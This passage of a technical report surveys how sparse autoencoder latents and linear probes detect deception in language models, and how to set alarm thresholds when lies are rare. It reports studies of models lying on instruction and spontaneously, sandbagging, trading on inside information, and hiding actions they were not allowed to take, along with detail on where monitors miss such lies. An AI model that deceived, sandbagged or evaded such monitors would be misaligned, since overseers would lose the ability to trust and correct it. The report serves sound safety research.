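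The method also leaves an activation unchanged if it is more than 2.5 standard deviations from the concept's mean, because there are too few examples there to estimate the density. This excludes the extreme upper tail, where Goldberg and colleagues found the clearest evidence. The problem is worse for rare features, which have few examples of any strength and even fewer extreme ones.

### From tokens to a whole response

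A detector usually has to judge a whole response, so it needs a pooling rule to combine the token scores into one. The next table compares four pooling rules on three invented responses of 1,000 tokens each, in which the latent is zero except where stated.

| Response | Maximum | Mean | Tokens firing | Share firing, and mean strength when firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens at strength 8 | 8 | 0.024 | 3 | 0.3%, 8 |
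| 24 tokens at strength 1 | 1 | 0.024 | 24 | 2.4%, 1 |
| 24 tokens at strength 8 | 8 | 0.192 | 24 | 2.4%, 8 |

The first and third responses have the same maximum, the first and second have the same mean, and the second and third have the same count. The two-part summary in the last column distinguishes all three, and multiplying its parts gives the mean. This summary applies the hurdle model's division between presence and strength to a response, but it is this report's proposal and has not been tested on a language model. The share can depend on how the model splits text into tokens. The Arabic latent typically fired only on the last token of a character split into several, so even a text entirely in Arabic could have a share well below 100 percent.

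Strength may matter less when a classifier can use many latents. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) added up each latent's activations over a text, replaced the total with 1 if it was above 1 and with 0 otherwise, and trained a classifier on these binary values. On tasks such as detecting toxic text, this worked about as well as using the strongest activations on each token, though the latter was sometimes slightly better. But strength still affects each binary value. A latent that fires at 0.05 on 30 tokens totals 1.5 and counts as present, while one that fires once at 0.9 does not.

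### How false alarms accumulate

Taking the maximum gives every token a chance to trigger a false alarm. If each of n tokens has an independent false positive rate of q, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose the gate wrongly opens on one token in 10,000, independently for each token, and a single opening flags the whole response. A response without the feature then has a 9.5 percent chance of being flagged if it is 1,000 tokens long, and a 63 percent chance if it is 10,000 tokens long. If one response in 10,000 has the feature and the detector catches all of them, only about one in 950 flagged responses of 1,000 tokens would have the feature.

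Reducing the false-positive rate to 1 percent per response would require a rate of about 1 in 100,000 per token. If scores without the feature are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the threshold must rise from 3.72 to 4.26. For a feature that raises the average score by 4, per-token recall then falls from 61 to 40 percent.

Neighboring tokens share context, so their errors are probably not independent. If false alarms always come in runs of ten tokens, the same rate per token produces a tenth as many separate alarms, and the chance of at least one in 1,000 tokens falls from 9.5 percent under independence to about 1 percent. If all the tokens in a response are wrong together, the chance is 0.01 percent. Under any form of dependence, the chance is at most nq, the number of tokens times the false alarm rate per token, which is 10 percent here, so independence is close to the worst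 case.

Dependence between errors also makes some remedies less effective. Requiring two firings instead of one reduces the false alarm rate from 9.5 to 0.5 percent if errors are independent, but doesn't help when false firings come in runs of ten. Dependence also lowers recall. If a feature is present on five tokens and the detector has 60 percent recall on each, it catches at least one 99 percent of the time when its errors are independent, but only 60 percent of the time when it misses all five together.

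### Which pooling rule works best?

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested several rules on very long inputs. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then hid such requests in long collections of code. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines tokens | False alarms on long harmless inputs | Long attacks missed |
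|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Mean weighted by learned attention | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Maximum over single tokens, five versions | 1.9–82.1% | 0–1.7% |
| Maximum over weighted means of 10 tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% |

The mean fails because the rest of the input dilutes the attack. If 100 tokens out of 900,000 each score 10 points higher, the mean rises by about 0.001. Most versions of the maximum are too sensitive on long inputs. The team chose thresholds using short inputs, and a false alarm rate that was acceptable there could produce many false alarms over hundreds of thousands of tokens.

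Averaging over ten tokens with equal weights before taking the maximum reduces an isolated spike from 10 to 1 but leaves a run of ten tokens at 5 unchanged. One version of the single-token maximum did about as well, with 1.9 percent false alarms and 1.7 percent misses. Training an attention probe directly on long inputs also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

A few example traces in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) also show why persistence can be useful. The study computes a probe's score from the running mean of the activation vectors as the model generates text. In error-free text, the score could briefly cross the threshold before settling below it. When the text contained an error, the score crossed the threshold after the error entered the mean and stayed above it. Some of this persistence comes from the averaging, because a running mean changes slowly once it includes many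 tokens.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested detectors of false statements in long answers. The maximum had the highest average AUC (the chance that a positive case scores above a negative one) in all six conditions. On the model Mistral-Nemo, its lead over the mean was 8.1 points for answers of up to 256 tokens and 12.1 points for answers of up to 1,024. The prompts and the proportions of positive cases also differed between the two lengths, so length may not explain the larger gap. AUC measures only ranking, so a high value does not mean one threshold will suit both lengths.

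By contrast, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that taking the maximum score across tokens worked less well than reading the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 in AUC for truthfulness. The study had fitted each direction on the last token, and the directions did not work as well on other tokens. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, the detector was trained on the maximum. A pooling rule is therefore safest when the probe was trained with it, which also matters when comparing results on deception.

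### Cascades and the limit set by the first stage

A cascade also has two stages, but its second stage does not estimate strength. A cheap detector screens every case, and a more expensive one decides the cases that the first passes on. Kramár and colleagues use a probe followed by a language model, with two thresholds on the probe's score:

- at or below the lower threshold, the input counts as harmless;
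- between the thresholds, the language model decides;
- at or above the upper threshold, the input counts as an attack.

The strength of the probe's score therefore determines whether the cascade sends an input to the language model. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges of most settings overlapped. The error measure weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. A cascade can catch attacks that the language model would miss, because it counts high probe scores as attacks without checking them with the model. It still misses any attack that scores at or below the lower threshold.

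In the earlier example, 100 of a million tokens have the feature, and it raises their average score by four standard deviations. Suppose a second detector examines every token above the first threshold, with a recall of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 2 percent on those tokens.

| First threshold | Passed on with the feature | Passed on without it | Found by the cascade | Final false alarms |
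|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 98 | 22,700 | 93 | 454 |
| 3.15 | 80 | 810 | 76 | 16 |
| 4.30 | 38 | 8 | 36 | Fewer than 1 |

With a first threshold of 4.30, even a perfect second detector could find only 38 of the 100. That threshold was best for a detector used alone, with misses and false alarms weighted equally, but it is too high for a first stage whose false alarms will get a second check. A threshold of 2 keeps 98 of the 100 and still passes only about 2 percent of the tokens to the second detector. There may be more final false alarms than shown, because the tokens that the first detector wrongly passes may also be harder for the second to classify.

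An SAE's gate can impose the same limit. A closed gate outputs zero whether the pre-activation was just below the threshold or far below it, so a second stage that receives only the latent's output can't distinguish these cases. To distinguish them, it would need the pre-activation or the original activation vector.

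## How well do gated features detect deception?

The main alternative to an SAE latent for detecting deception is a linear probe trained on the same activation vectors. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, tested such probes. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, probes trained on factual falsehoods also worked on strategic deception in realistic scenarios, including insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). One probe read the activations after the researchers had added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and filled in the answer "No". *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) says this probe separated deceptive responses from control responses near-perfectly.

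They then tried the same follow-up question on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B with four other kinds of lie. The AUC averaged 0.41, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The model, the training data and the lies all differed from Apollo's, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together, the results show that a high score on one collection of lies is weak evidence of a high score on another.

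### Do latents improve on the activations they come from?

Moustafa and colleagues compared probes on activation vectors with probes on SAE latents, using layer 31 of Gemma-2-27B. The 131,072 latents came from Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs. The researchers trained both kinds of probe on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of paired truthful and deceptive responses that Hollinsworth and colleagues also used.

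The test lies came from Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues published in 2025. Its labels depend on evidence that the model believes something other than what it says. For example, a model that denies knowing a user's gender counts as lying only if parallel tests show that it does know. The table gives results for logistic regression, the simplest probe, which flags a response when its estimated probability of deception exceeds 50 percent.

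| Kind of lie | AUC, activations | AUC, latents | Recall, activations | Recall, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, on instruction | 0.67 | 0.67 | 93% | 86% |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 22% | 11% |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 32% | 29% |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 32% | 13% |

Probes on latents never had a higher AUC here than probes on activations, and their recall was lower in every row. Moustafa and colleagues leave false positive rates to future work, but the figures in the first row imply a minimum. Lowering a threshold can't reduce recall, so the AUC must be at least the recall multiplied by one minus the false positive rate. With an AUC of 0.67 and a recall of 93 percent, the probe on activations must flag at least 28 percent of honest responses. The same calculation gives a minimum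 of 22 percent for the probe on latents.

The team calls the last two tests, where a harmful request puts pressure on the model, a partial exception because latents improved some individual probes. On denials of hazardous knowledge, latents raised the recall of one probe, which also uses products of pairs of inputs, from 20 to 36 percent, but lowered its AUC from 0.54 to 0.48. More responses crossed the 50 percent cut-off, but the scores separated lies from honest answers no better than before. Averaged over all seven probes, AUC stayed at 0.51 on the wrong answers and fell from 0.46 to 0.42 on the denials.

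The latents kept most of the relevant information. When the team trained a new probe on half of each test set, using activations read after the follow-up question, and tested it on the other half, AUC ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 for both activations and latents. The larger problem was that probes trained on DolusChat did not generalize to other lies.

A probe that detects one kind of deception can rank answers backwards on another. On Mistral-Small, a logistic probe at the deeper of two layers had an AUC of 0.84 on the model's false claims about itself but 0.13 on denials of hazardous knowledge, where it usually scored the honest answer as more deceptive. Reversing its scores would raise the second AUC to 0.87 but lower the first to 0.16. The best training data also depended on the test. At that layer, training on fabrications worked best for the model's false claims about itself, and training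 on omissions worked best for both harm-pressure tests. A mixture of all the lie types was never best. A single "deception" latent would have to respond to all of these kinds of deception, and the results give little reason to expect that one direction could.

### Three SAE designs on a small model

*nanochat-d32 Deception SAE Batch* (DeLeeuw, 2026) compares Gated, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs on nanochat-d32, an open model with 1.88 billion parameters. DeLeeuw ran each scenario many times with some randomness in the model's choice of words, so the same prompt produced both honest and deceptive completions. A probe therefore can't succeed just by detecting an instruction to lie, although it could still benefit from detecting which scenarios produce more deception. Google's Gemini labeled 650 completions deceptive and 677 honest.

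The table shows results at layer 12, where the probe on activation vectors did best. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and one minus the false positive rate. The middle column gives the figures for the SAEs trained on all the completions.

| Input to the probe | Average number of active units | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Activation vector | All 2,048 entries | 86.9% |
| Gated SAE | 4,025 of 8,192 | 83.4% |
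| JumpReLU SAE | 2,461 of 8,192 | 82.7% |
| TopK SAE | 64 of 8,192 | 65.8% |

All three SAEs lowered accuracy, but the comparison is weak evidence about well-trained sparse gates. The Gated and JumpReLU SAEs were hardly sparse, with more active latents than the activation vector has entries. The TopK SAE was sparse, but only 73 of its latents ever fired during training, so its probe had few features to use. This SAE still explained 99.6 percent of the variance in the activation vectors, which shows that an SAE can reconstruct its input almost perfectly while losing much of the information needed to detect deception.

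No single latent distinguished deceptive completions from honest ones nearly as well as the probe on activation vectors. The best latent, in the Gated SAE, had a mean activation that differed by 0.58 standard deviations between the two kinds of completion. If its activations were normally distributed with equal spread for both kinds, it would score a deceptive completion above an honest one 66 percent of the time. The probe did so 92 percent of the time.

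The labels also measure different things in different scenarios. In three of the nine, the model receives a secret identity, such as a werewolf, and the label records whether it keeps to that role. For this reason, DeLeeuw warns against using these SAEs as deception detectors, and notes that nanochat-d32 was not deceiving strategically in any scenario.

### Where does the information go?

A study of harmful requests explains more clearly why latents fall behind, although it does not involve deception. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect prompts that ask for help with something harmful. They tested the probes on different datasets and on new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

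Linear probes on the activation vectors were almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe using one latent could not fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks.

The SAE left out some of the useful information in the activation vector. The team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, which combines the contributions of every active latent, and this probe also did significantly worse on new prompts than the one trained on the original activations. Choosing more than 20 latents or lowering a probe's threshold would therefore not recover the missing information.

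Training the SAEs further on conversations closed about half the gap. This is consistent with the original SAEs having too few latents for features that are rare in general text but common in chats. The team offers two explanations for the rest. Harmful intent may be a combination of many concepts, which a probe can add up but nothing in SAE training favors storing in one latent. Alternatively, the model may have a single direction for harmful intent that the SAE failed to learn.

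Results on other concepts are similar. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an evaluation by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues of 113 yes-or-no classification tasks on Gemma-2-9B. Probes on latents did no better than probes on activations, even when one class was rare, training data were scarce or some labels were wrong. One might expect latents to help most when a class is rare, because they are learned from unlabeled text and could make up for the lack of labeled examples.

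An SAE computes its latents from the activation vector, so they cannot contain information that the vector lacks. They can help only by making the information in the vector easier to learn from or to understand.

### Why did the "deception" latents stay silent?

The simplest way to use a gate is to search for a latent labeled "deception" and raise an alarm when it fires, which requires no training. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw and three coauthors tested this with a game based on the board game Secret Hitler. The prompt gives the model an invented record of play and tells it that it secretly leads the Fascist team. The other players then demand to know which side it is on. Telling the truth will probably lose the game, and nothing enforces the rule against lying. Because the prompt states the model's role, it is easy to tell whether the model lied. All 38 models lied at least once, with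 2 to 30 trials per model.

The team used Gemma Scope latents that already had automatic labels to examine the lies. Latents labeled "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" stayed at zero in most examples. Only one of the expected latents, labeled "secrecy in interactions", fired reliably.

An SAE's deception latents can miss a lie because their labels are wrong, because the SAE has no latent for that kind of lie, or because the right latent scored just below its threshold. Wrong labels are the most likely explanation here. Automatic labels usually come from a language model that is given the passages on which a latent fires and describes what they have in common. A latent that fires on articles about political falsehoods would get a label about falsehoods, but a player who falsely says "I am a Liberal" is not discussing falsehoods.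 If the latent detects that topic, its gate correctly stayed closed, and the mistake was to use it as a detector of lying.

We can't tell from the secrecy latent whether the SAE lacks a latent for lying. The game is full of secret roles, so the secrecy latent might fire just as often when the model tells the truth. Comparing its activations on lies and truthful answers to the same prompt would show whether it responds to the lie or to the game's setting.

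A closed gate is the least supported explanation, though outputs of zero are consistent with it. If the latents' pre-activations were higher for lies than for truthful answers, a lower threshold would help. If the pre-activations were the same but a linear probe on the activation vectors could distinguish lies from truthful answers, the likely cause would be a missing latent or a feature spread over many latents.

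The team also tried to stop the lies by adjusting more than 100 latents with deception-related labels in Llama 3.3 70B. They turned these latents down as far as possible and also turned some up, but the model kept lying about its role. Turning down a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the method worked on an ordinary topic. This suggests that none of the deception-labeled latents caused the lie by itself, but several together could still have caused it, and the experiment used a different model from the one with the silent latents.

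Latents did better in a second experiment, where the team ignored the labels. They gave Llama 149 prompts offering a chance to trade on inside information and compared responses that made the trade with refusals. In two-dimensional plots of the latents' activations, the two groups formed separate clusters. But the latents that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". A response that places an order contains more trading language than a refusal, so the clusters may reflect what the responses say. Making the trade is also not in itself a lie. The team gives no recall or false positive rate for the plots and describes all its results as preliminary.

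### Instructed and spontaneous lies

Most of these studies rely on lies that someone requested or set up. Hollinsworth and colleagues measured how much difference an instruction to lie makes. They had two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, write truthful and deceptive replies to the DolusChat scenarios. In each scenario, the model has damaging information, such as details of a data breach, and a user asks a related question. Many of the deceptive replies followed an added instruction such as "Please be deceptive in your response," while others came without one. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini labeled the replies.

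The detector was a linear probe that read the model's middle layer at the end of each reply. Its AUC on all the deceptive replies together was 0.94 for the smaller model and 0.98 for the larger one. The team then separated instructed from spontaneous lies and calculated a paired AUC, the chance that a lie scores above the truthful reply to the same scenario. Pairing prevents the probe from scoring well just by recognizing scenarios where lies are common.

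| Model | Training data for the probe | Paired AUC, spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | The model's own replies | 0.61 |
| Llama 8B | Replies from other sources | 0.54 |
| Llama 70B | The model's own replies | 0.72 |
| Llama 70B | Replies from other sources | 0.53 |

The paired AUC for instructed lies was between 0.90 and 1.00. At the threshold used in practice, the detector flagged 9 percent of spontaneous lies from the 8B model and 2 percent of those from the 70B model.

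This failure didn't show in the overall AUC because spontaneous lies were a small minority of deceptive replies, 271 of 2,979 for the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 for the 70B model. (Elsewhere the paper gives the share of deceptive replies written without an instruction as 27 to 29 percent.) If a detector caught every instructed lie from the 70B model and 2 percent of the spontaneous ones, its overall recall would be 96 percent.

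The probe might do better with more suitable training examples. Even the probes trained on the models' own replies learned mostly from instructed lies. Luikham's probes did far better on spontaneous fabrications after training on spontaneous responses, but those fabrications were probably easier to recognize than the evasions and omissions that Hollinsworth and colleagues collected.

### What the target recall changed

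Hollinsworth and colleagues built their detector to help train models, so a missed lie can affect what the model learns. In their method, a careful, expensive reviewer checks every reply the detector flags, and a cheap reviewer checks the rest. The cheap reviewer is easily fooled. In the simulation, it prefers an undetected lie to a truthful reply 73 percent of the time, while the careful reviewer prefers a flagged lie only 12 percent of the time. Training then rewards the model for the kinds of replies the reviewers prefer.

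Training therefore rewards lying less often when the target recall is higher. The reviewers prefer the lie in about 36 percent of pairs at a recall of 60 percent, and in 18 percent of pairs at a recall of 90 percent. At a recall of 99 percent, they prefer it in 12.5 percent of pairs, almost as few as if the careful reviewer had checked every lie.

Llama 8B gave deceptive replies to 30 percent of test prompts before training and to 74 percent after training with a target recall of 70 percent. With a target of at least 90 percent, undetected deception was roughly 10 to 20 percent in the 8B and 70B models. With a target of 99 percent, undetected deception fell as model size increased, from 34 percent at 1 billion parameters to 14 percent at 405 billion.

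High recall was cheap when the detector's training data matched the replies it had to judge. At 90 percent recall, fewer than 3 percent of truthful replies raised an alarm for every model above 1 billion parameters. The cost rose sharply when the data did not match:

- Detectors for Qwen models, trained on a different collection of lies, flagged more than 30 percent of truthful replies at 90 percent recall.
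- A Llama 8B detector trained on that collection flagged roughly 50 percent at 99 percent recall.
- A detector trained on replies from other sources flagged more than half of Llama 8B's own truthful replies at the higher recall targets.

Setting recall in advance did not make these detectors more robust. It turned their difficulty with unfamiliar data into false alarms.

A detector can also meet a recall target for all lies together while missing many of the spontaneous ones. The 70B model gave 2,928 deceptive replies, of which 122 were spontaneous lies. A detector with 95 percent recall could miss 146 deceptive replies, so it could miss every spontaneous lie. With 99 percent recall, it could miss only 29, so it would have to catch at least 93 of the spontaneous lies, or 76 percent. If the spontaneous lies had the same distribution of scores as truthful replies to the same scenarios, as a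 paired AUC near 0.5 would suggest, the threshold needed to catch that many would also flag about three quarters of those truthful replies.

### Why are the lies that matter most the hardest to label?

A company that runs a language model can find an instruction to lie by reading the prompt, without looking at the model's activations. Activations are most useful for detecting lies that nobody requested, because the prompt gives no direct warning of them. These lies are rare in the available data and often hard to recognize, even for someone who has all the facts.

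Many of the spontaneous lies that the Llama detector missed were subtle, misleading by leaving something out, using a euphemism or inventing surrounding details. In one scenario, a religious leader asks whether donation shipments have been safe, although explosives have passed through the system undetected. Both the "truthful" and the "deceptive" reply begin by praising the system and then disclose the explosives in nearly the same words. The detector gave both replies a 0.09 probability of deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore do not treat the low scores as strong evidence that the detector is broken.

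The deception labels are uncertain. GPT-4o, the judge used for the team's trained models, agreed with one person's labels on 86 percent of 50 replies, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 76 to 94 percent. The labels also depended on the judge's prompt. For the same 200 replies from Llama 8B, an older prompt gave a deception rate of 23.5 percent and a newer one gave 30 percent. A person reviewed the 27 replies that received different labels under the two prompts and considered 11 truthful, 9 deceptive and 7 ambiguous.

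Searching for rare lies can add to these errors. Suppose a model answers honestly every time, and a judge wrongly labels 5 percent of honest answers deceptive. If researchers sample ten answers per prompt and keep any that the judge labels deceptive, they will find a "lie" for about 40 percent of prompts, assuming the errors are independent. Such mistakes are less common when the model is told to lie, because more of its answers really are deceptive. Label errors could therefore account for part of the low paired AUC on spontaneous lies, and a better detector would not fix that part.

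Liars' Bench reduces the problem by checking separately what the model knows. But this check doesn't establish the model's motive, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda's definition of strategic deception depends on motive. For example, a model that denies having hazardous knowledge may only be following a learned habit of refusing. The method also requires questions whose answers researchers can check, so it works better for false statements about known facts than for omissions or reassuring wording.

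A useful collection of spontaneous lies would need scenarios that resemble ordinary use, evidence of what the model knew, and truthful replies to the same prompts. It would also need enough lies to measure recall. The reported 2 percent for the 70B model is only two or three lies out of 122.

### What latents can find without labels

These results concern concepts that researchers chose in advance. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful when researchers do not yet know what to look for. An SAE gives researchers a large list of candidate concepts, which they can search for ones that differ between two groups of texts or predict some outcome. The groups could be replies from two versions of a model, so no one has to label deception first.

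An unreliable gate does less harm in this kind of search. Suppose a latent fires on 30 percent of replies that leave out bad news and 1 percent of other replies. As a detector, it would miss 70 percent of the omissions, but among 500 replies of each kind, it would fire on about 150 with omissions and 5 without, a clear difference. Once someone has worked out what the latent responds to, they can label the replies for that property directly and check whether the difference is real. This check doesn't use the latent, so the latent's misses don't affect the final result.

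Researchers have already used SAEs to find unexpected patterns in data. Peng and colleagues cite work that examined the human preferences used to train chatbots and found that people often preferred toxic responses. At Google DeepMind, SAE latents helped Smith and colleagues discover that the harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in formatting, including whether they ended in brackets. A probe could have scored well by detecting the brackets instead of harm. The team removed the differences before comparing methods, which probably helped the linear probes as well. They think they could have found the problem without an SAE, given more time.

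For deception, this suggests using latents to look for differences between suspicious and ordinary replies, then collecting labeled examples of any differences found and training a probe on them. The search can miss rare features because it only finds concepts for which the SAE has a latent.

### Activation monitors at Anthropic

Anthropic has begun to monitor its models with tools that read their activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Jack Lindsey explains that the company's interpretability team used to work mainly toward a complete account of how a network operates, by breaking it into understandable components. The team now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including detecting misaligned behavior that a model does not mention in its writing.

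One reason is that reading what a model writes may catch fewer problems as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved outside planned deception tests, including trying to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" in those cases, which nobody had labeled in advance.

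The team has found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but has made more progress with tools that translate internal activity into text. Anthropic runs monitors based on these tools in production. Nobody has to choose the right label beforehand, as they would for an alarm attached to one latent, but a person or another model still has to decide whether the written description indicates a problem. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

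## How should a detection threshold be set and checked when positives are rare?

A detector can catch 95 percent of true cases, wrongly flag only 1 percent of the others, and still be wrong about nearly everything it flags. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive. Of a million responses, 100 are then deceptive, and the detector finds 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 honest responses, so its precision is 95/10,094, or 0.9 percent.

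For a base rate π, recall R and false positive rate F,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

On a test set with equal numbers of deceptive and honest responses, the same detector has a precision of 99 percent. To reach a precision of even 50 percent in actual use, its false positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

A threshold tuned on a balanced test set is too low for a rare feature, unless misses are far more harmful than false alarms. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores and equal costs, the best threshold was 2.00 at a base rate of 50 percent and 4.30 at 0.01 percent. Balanced test sets are also usually too small to measure the low false positive rates needed for rare features. Among 1,000 honest responses, a detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 raises no false alarms 90 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 1 in 2,000 raises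 none 61 percent of the time. Among a million honest responses, the first raises about 100 false alarms and the second about 500.

### Five ways to choose a threshold

One option is to decide how many false alarms are acceptable and then maximize recall within that limit. A team that can review 100 false alarms per million responses needs a false positive rate of at most 1 in 10,000. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the best rule under such a limit flags the cases with the highest likelihood ratio. If that ratio rises with the detector's score, the best rule is a threshold on that score, and a team can set it using only cases without the feature.

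With n such cases and a limit of α, a safe threshold is the k-th highest score, where k is the largest number for which

P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k − 1) ≤ 5%

To be 95 percent confident that the true false positive rate is below 1 in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 cases where the feature is absent, and it sets the threshold at the highest score among them. With 100,000 such cases, it can use the fifth-highest score.

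Negative examples are easy to collect because nearly all ordinary responses lack the feature. But at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 100,000 contains about ten responses that have it, and these probably score near the top. Leaving them in would make the threshold too high, so someone has to read the highest-scoring responses and remove those with the feature.

A team that knows the costs of a miss, c_FN, and a false alarm, c_FP, can use the earlier cost rule, which flags a response when its presence probability is above

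c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the rule is to flag anything with a probability of being positive above about 1 percent. This rule needs calibrated probabilities, which depend on the base rate. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a flag requires a likelihood ratio of about 10,000 if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and about 100 if a miss is 100 times worse. The weakest activations of the Arabic latent, with a ratio of 256, would be enough only if a miss is 100 times worse.

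Reviewers may care more about the false discovery rate. In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure that keeps it at or below a chosen limit q. Each case gets a p-value, the probability that a case without the feature would score at least as high. The procedure ranks the N cases from smallest to largest p-value, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/N, and flags the first k cases. The guarantee holds when the cases are independent, and under some forms of positive dependence.

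This procedure needs accurate p-values far into the tail, though it does not need a base rate. To flag 50 responses out of a million at q = 10 percent, the 50th p-value must be at most 5 in a million. If the team has only 10,000 feature-absent cases for comparison, no p-value can be below about 1 in 10,000, so the procedure flags nothing unless at least 1,000 responses score above all of those cases.

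Bradley Efron's local false discovery rate applies to a single score s:

fdr(s) = (1 − π) f₀(s) / f(s)

Here f₀ is the density of scores when the feature is absent, and f is the density of all scores. The result is one minus the presence probability, so a spike-and-slab model gives it directly. The same probability can therefore be used for both the cost rule and a false discovery limit. Suppose five responses have presence probabilities of 99, 95, 90, 70 and 40 percent. If misses and false alarms have equal costs, the cost rule flags the first four. A false discovery limit of 10 percent allows only the first three. The expected share of false alarms among those three is 5.3 percent, and adding the fourth would raise it to 11.5 percent.

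A threshold that limits the overall share of false flags can still flag doubtful cases. At the threshold of 4.30 in the earlier example, 82 percent of all flags are correct, but a response that scores exactly 4.30 has only a 50 percent chance of having the feature.

Conformal methods set a threshold from the ranks of labeled scores, without assuming any shape for their distribution. To limit misses to a rate α, a team can take n labeled cases with the feature and set the threshold at the j-th lowest score, where j is α(n + 1) rounded down. A new case with the feature then scores below the threshold with probability at most α, provided it comes from the same source as the labeled ones. Limiting misses to 5 percent requires at least 19 labeled cases with the feature, and limiting them to 1 percent requires 99. These guarantees are averages over possible sets of labeled cases. To be 95 percent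 confident that the particular threshold chosen meets the limit, a team needs at least 59 cases for 5 percent and 299 for 1 percent.

This guarantee holds when the base rate changes, because the threshold depends only on cases with the feature, but a new kind of deception could break it. Conformal methods that start from a classifier's probabilities may need to correct those probabilities when the base rate changes. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) considers a classifier trained with one set of class frequencies and used with another. Correcting for bias alone was not enough, because the probabilities were miscalibrated even without the change.

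| Rule | What it limits | Labeled cases needed | Needs the base rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman–Pearson | False positive rate | Many without the feature | No |
| Expected cost | Total harm from errors | Both kinds | Yes |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Share of flags that are wrong | Very many without the feature | No |
| Local false discovery rate | Chance that a particular flag is wrong | Both kinds, or a fitted mixture model | Yes |
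| Conformal threshold | Miss rate | Some with the feature | No |

### Adjusting for a different base rate

Training data for a rare feature usually contain a much larger share of positives than real use does. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) recommends collecting data this way on purpose. In one dataset it describes, only 1,042 of 303,814 pairs of countries were at war. Researchers can keep every war and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs without losing much accuracy, because an extra war usually reduces the uncertainty in the estimates more than an extra case of peace.

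A model trained on such a sample gives probabilities that are correct for the sample's base rate, π₀. The conversion to the real base rate, π₁, is

p₁/(1 − p₁) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × [π₁/(1 − π₁)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

Correcting a logistic regression for the real base rate changes only its constant term, so the ranking of the responses stays the same. If half the training responses were deceptive but the real base rate is 1 in 10,000, an output of 99 percent becomes about 1 percent, and an output of 50 percent becomes 0.01 percent.

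The conversion is valid only if the researchers chose the positives and negatives in the same way. King and Zeng give the example of comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who don't have the disease. The patients also differ from the sample in having sought care and had the right tests. A detector trained on lies from staged scenarios and honest replies from ordinary chats has the same problem, because it can learn to recognize the scenarios. One of King and Zeng's solutions is to choose the comparison group from people who took the same cancer test. For lies, this would mean using truthful replies to the same prompts.

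King and Zeng show that logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events, sometimes substantially even with thousands of observations. Allison's *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* (2012) points out that the number of positives matters more than their share, so 20 positives in 1,000 cases are a problem but 2,000 in 100,000 are plenty. The teaching notes *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression* recommend adding a penalty to the likelihood, which keeps the estimates finite even when the inputs separate the two classes perfectly. Perfect separation is common for linear probes, because a probe with thousands of inputs can fit almost any set of labels on a few hundred examples.

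### When the new base rate is unknown

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) estimates the new base rate from unlabeled data. The procedure, as described in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019), starts with the training base rate as its estimate. It then repeatedly adjusts each predicted probability for the current estimate and averages the adjusted probabilities to get the next estimate.

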